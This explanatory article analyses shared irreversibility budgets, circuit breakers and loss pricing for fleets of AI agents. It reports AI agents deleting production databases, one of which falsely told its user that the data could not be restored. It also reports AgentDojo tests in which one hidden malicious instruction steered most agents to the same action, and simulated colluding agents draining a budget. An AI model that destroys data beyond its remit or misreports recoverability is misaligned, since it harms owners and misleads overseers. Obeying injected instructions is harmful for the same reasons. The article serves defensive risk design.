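| Agents | Expected orders | Loss with individual limits only | Orders that fit in the shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | Within the tolerance | All |
| 50 | 150 | 2.4 times the tolerance | 21% |
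| 200 | 600 | 9.7 times the tolerance | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 48 times the tolerance | 1% |

The figure is 48 because twenty times as many agents place twenty times as many orders, and 2.4 × 20 = 48. At that size, the company would have a problem even without the alert, because 500 routine orders would lose about $1.9 million. The shared budget still keeps losses near half the tolerance, but routine orders alone would use it up in about 64 of the 1,000 steps. A company that expands its fleet this much has to raise its tolerance or accept that its agents will be idle for most of the day.

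### Why reacting to losses is too late

A circuit breaker is a simpler safeguard that stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's test, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were reported to the breaker immediately. A reporting delay of fifty steps raised it to 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as bad as having no breaker. The burst of losses, at over $9,000 per step, lasts only fifty steps, so it was over by the time the breaker could respond.

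The instant breaker would let through about 67 typical orders, twice as many as the budget would, with a small overshoot. But a company can't know its residual loss the moment an agent places an order, because it first has to find out what it can cancel or recover. The budget avoids this delay by charging an estimated loss before the order is placed.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, make a similar argument about irreversible actions in general. They prove that monitoring and intervention cannot lower the chance of a disaster that is complete before anyone can respond. The proof assumes that no review can intercept the action, so it applies to a breaker that acts on past losses but not to a gate that checks every order before it goes out.

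### What the limit costs

The budget allowed all routine orders that arrived before the burst, but only about 18 of the 125 orders in the burst (14 percent). It was then empty, so later routine orders had to wait for the next refill, however small their risk. The algorithm serves orders as they arrive, so the 18 that got through were the earliest rather than the most valuable.

A larger budget lets through more of the burst but protects less well. With a budget of $500,000 and the same tolerance of $250,000, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33 percent of runs.

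One workflow can also crowd out another. When a runaway workflow shared a ledger with a well-behaved one, the well-behaved one completed only 48 percent of its work. A sub-budget of 60 percent of the total raised this to 89 percent by leaving money that the runaway workflow could not use.

Fair-share caps apply the same idea to individual agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried a cap of 5 percent of the budget, or $12,500 per agent. In a test with colluding agents, the cap reduced the value of their successful transfers from $459,000 to $200,000. Forty colluders could still use up the budget together, since their caps total twice its size, but they could not exceed it. The cap also restricts honest agents. An agent with two typical orders could place only one, because the two charges total $15,600.

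The company can let important orders through with audited exceptions. An authorized person or department approves an order, and the software charges it to a separate account instead of the ordinary budget. The company has to limit the number of exceptions per day, or agents could get around the budget by flooding the approver with requests. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 exceptions restored 93 percent of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of possible loss. The study's count of overdrawn runs excludes approved losses, so a careless approver could take the company past its tolerance without the excess showing up in the results.

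A short refill period limits bursts, but an attacker can spread a campaign over several periods. In a test with three periods, 72 percent of such a campaign got through.

A budget can even increase harm if it directs checks to the wrong actions. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that each took 20 actions, with software that chose which actions to check. They then gave each agent a running risk budget and required extra checks on its actions once the budget was used up. With the same amount of computing, the share of runs with a seriously harmful error rose from 7.02 to 11.82 percent, because the extra checks fell on harmless late actions and left less computing time for checking dangerous ones. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's software refuses late actions instead of checking them, so it would not have this particular problem, but both systems treat a harmless action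 more strictly just because it comes late.

### When the charges are wrong

The software guarantees only that the charges add up to no more than the budget. Whether the losses do too depends on the prices. These are the results of several pricing errors, each over 300 runs:

| Error | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| All charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers count as refundable | 77% |
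| The burst lowers average recovery from 75 to 25 percent | 59% |
| The same, but charges rise after 5 time steps | 39% |
| The same, but charges rise after 10 time steps | No improvement |

Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget. The software admits 64 typical orders, which lose $240,000 on average, so losses on a slightly unlucky day exceed the tolerance. Nothing in the ledger reveals the error. Charges that are too high are easier to notice, because agents can't get their work done. When charges were four times the correct level, only 5 percent of the proposed value went through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side.

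A crude way to do this is to count every order against the budget at its full value, but that wastes much of the budget. When agents made a mix of refundable and final purchases, counting each type at its likely loss let them buy 1.8 times as much. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the two types became more alike. The advantage also depends on identifying the types correctly, as the 77 percent in the table shows.

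Losses with a common cause are the hardest to price. When recoveries are independent, the budget has a wide safety margin because it adds up charges as if every order turned out badly. The actual loss on 32 orders of $15,000 would be about $120,000, give or take $12,000. Even 59 such orders would stay within the tolerance about 95 percent of the time.

That margin disappears if the event that makes all the agents buy also makes their purchases hard to reverse. For example, a supplier that is short of stock may stop accepting cancellations, or a falling market may leave nobody to resell to. At a recovery rate of 25 percent, a burst order loses $11,250 instead of $3,750. The 18 burst orders then lose about $202,000 and the 14 earlier orders about $53,000, or $255,000 in total. This is almost exactly the tolerance, which is why a little over half of the runs exceeded it.

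Raising the charges as soon as recovery worsens would solve the problem, but there is little time to do it. During the burst, agents propose 2.5 orders per step, so the 18 admitted orders use up the rest of the budget in about seven steps. A correction after ten steps would affect none of them.

Nor does a larger fleet average out such losses. Nagaraj and Lee show this for a shared event that has probability p and costs each agent M, on top of an ordinary average loss of μ. In a very large fleet, the average loss per agent in the worst 5 percent of cases is

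μ + Mp/0.05

provided p is at most 5 percent. If μ is $100, M is $10,000 and p is 1 percent, this comes to $2,100 per agent. Without the shared event it would be $100. Adding agents does not reduce the difference.

### Evidence that agents act together

The simulation assumes that an alert makes all the agents buy, so it cannot show that real agents would. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. Actions with outside effects, such as paying, deleting or sending, made up 22 percent of tool calls.

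Across repeated attempts at 165 tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, the task largely determined which kind of outside action an agent took. This is weak evidence about fleets, because agents with the same job naturally use the same tools.

AgentDojo provides a better test because it hides one malicious instruction where agents with different jobs will come across it. For the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84 percent of agents took the same outside action, and the lowest figure was 48 percent. The runs were separate, but they show how a single message could lead much of a fleet to take the same action. They don't show whether the resulting losses would also be harder to recover, the condition that caused the overdrafts in 59 percent of the simulated runs.

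Agents can also converge on the same choice without any malicious message. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had fifty agents choose among twenty trucking companies. On the first day, agents using OpenAI's models sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to the same company. Agents using Anthropic's and Google's models also chose that company most often, and mixing all three had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the choices were. Showing agents each company's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third. An owner could try showing agents how much of the risk budget is left, though this might encourage them to hurry.

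Asking agents to act differently from one another only partly works. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of players each named something, such as a city, and were rewarded for giving different answers. Two people gave the same answer 3.5 percent of the time, and two copies of one language model did so 27 percent of the time. The rate for pairs of different models was between those two.

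More capable models may be more alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading situations and measured the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If the average correlation between agents is ρ and each agent's variance is σ², the variance of the average of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

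Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. In the experiment, ρσ² was about half of σ², so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half the variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models, although seven models are too few to establish a general trend.

Agents that act alike can be helpful or harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, agents with accurate information together moved the price closer to its true value. When all the agents read the same false commentary, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with purely random traders. A loss budget would limit the damage from false commentary, but it would also restrict useful trades by well-informed agents.

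### Finding a price for each action

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler knew the correct charge because they had written the rule for how much the company recovers. A real owner would have to estimate the charge. Insurers normally base such estimates on past claims, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that there is no history of settled claims for AI agents yet.

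Xu and colleagues instead calculate a likely loss from the agent's actions, the value of what it can damage and the terms of the insurance. In a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 when every customer paid the same price. But the losses in that test came from documented rules, not actual claims. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 estimates they reviewed, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but not that they predict real losses. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because the records of an agent that can do anything are too varied to compare.

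The agent is a poor source for the estimate. In 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database and told him that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it. An estimate based on the agent's answer would have been far too high. If an agent wrongly said that a loss could be undone, the estimate would be too low and would let a dangerous action through.

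The right charge can also change when the agent and the action stay the same. In April 2026, another agent deleted the main database of the company PocketOS. The cloud provider, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the data, but later restored it, apparently in full. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Railway then extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. If a company can reverse a deletion in that time, its expected loss is much smaller, and so is the charge. Owners can therefore make room in an irreversibility budget without raising the limit, by adding backups, cancellation periods and delays before an action becomes final.
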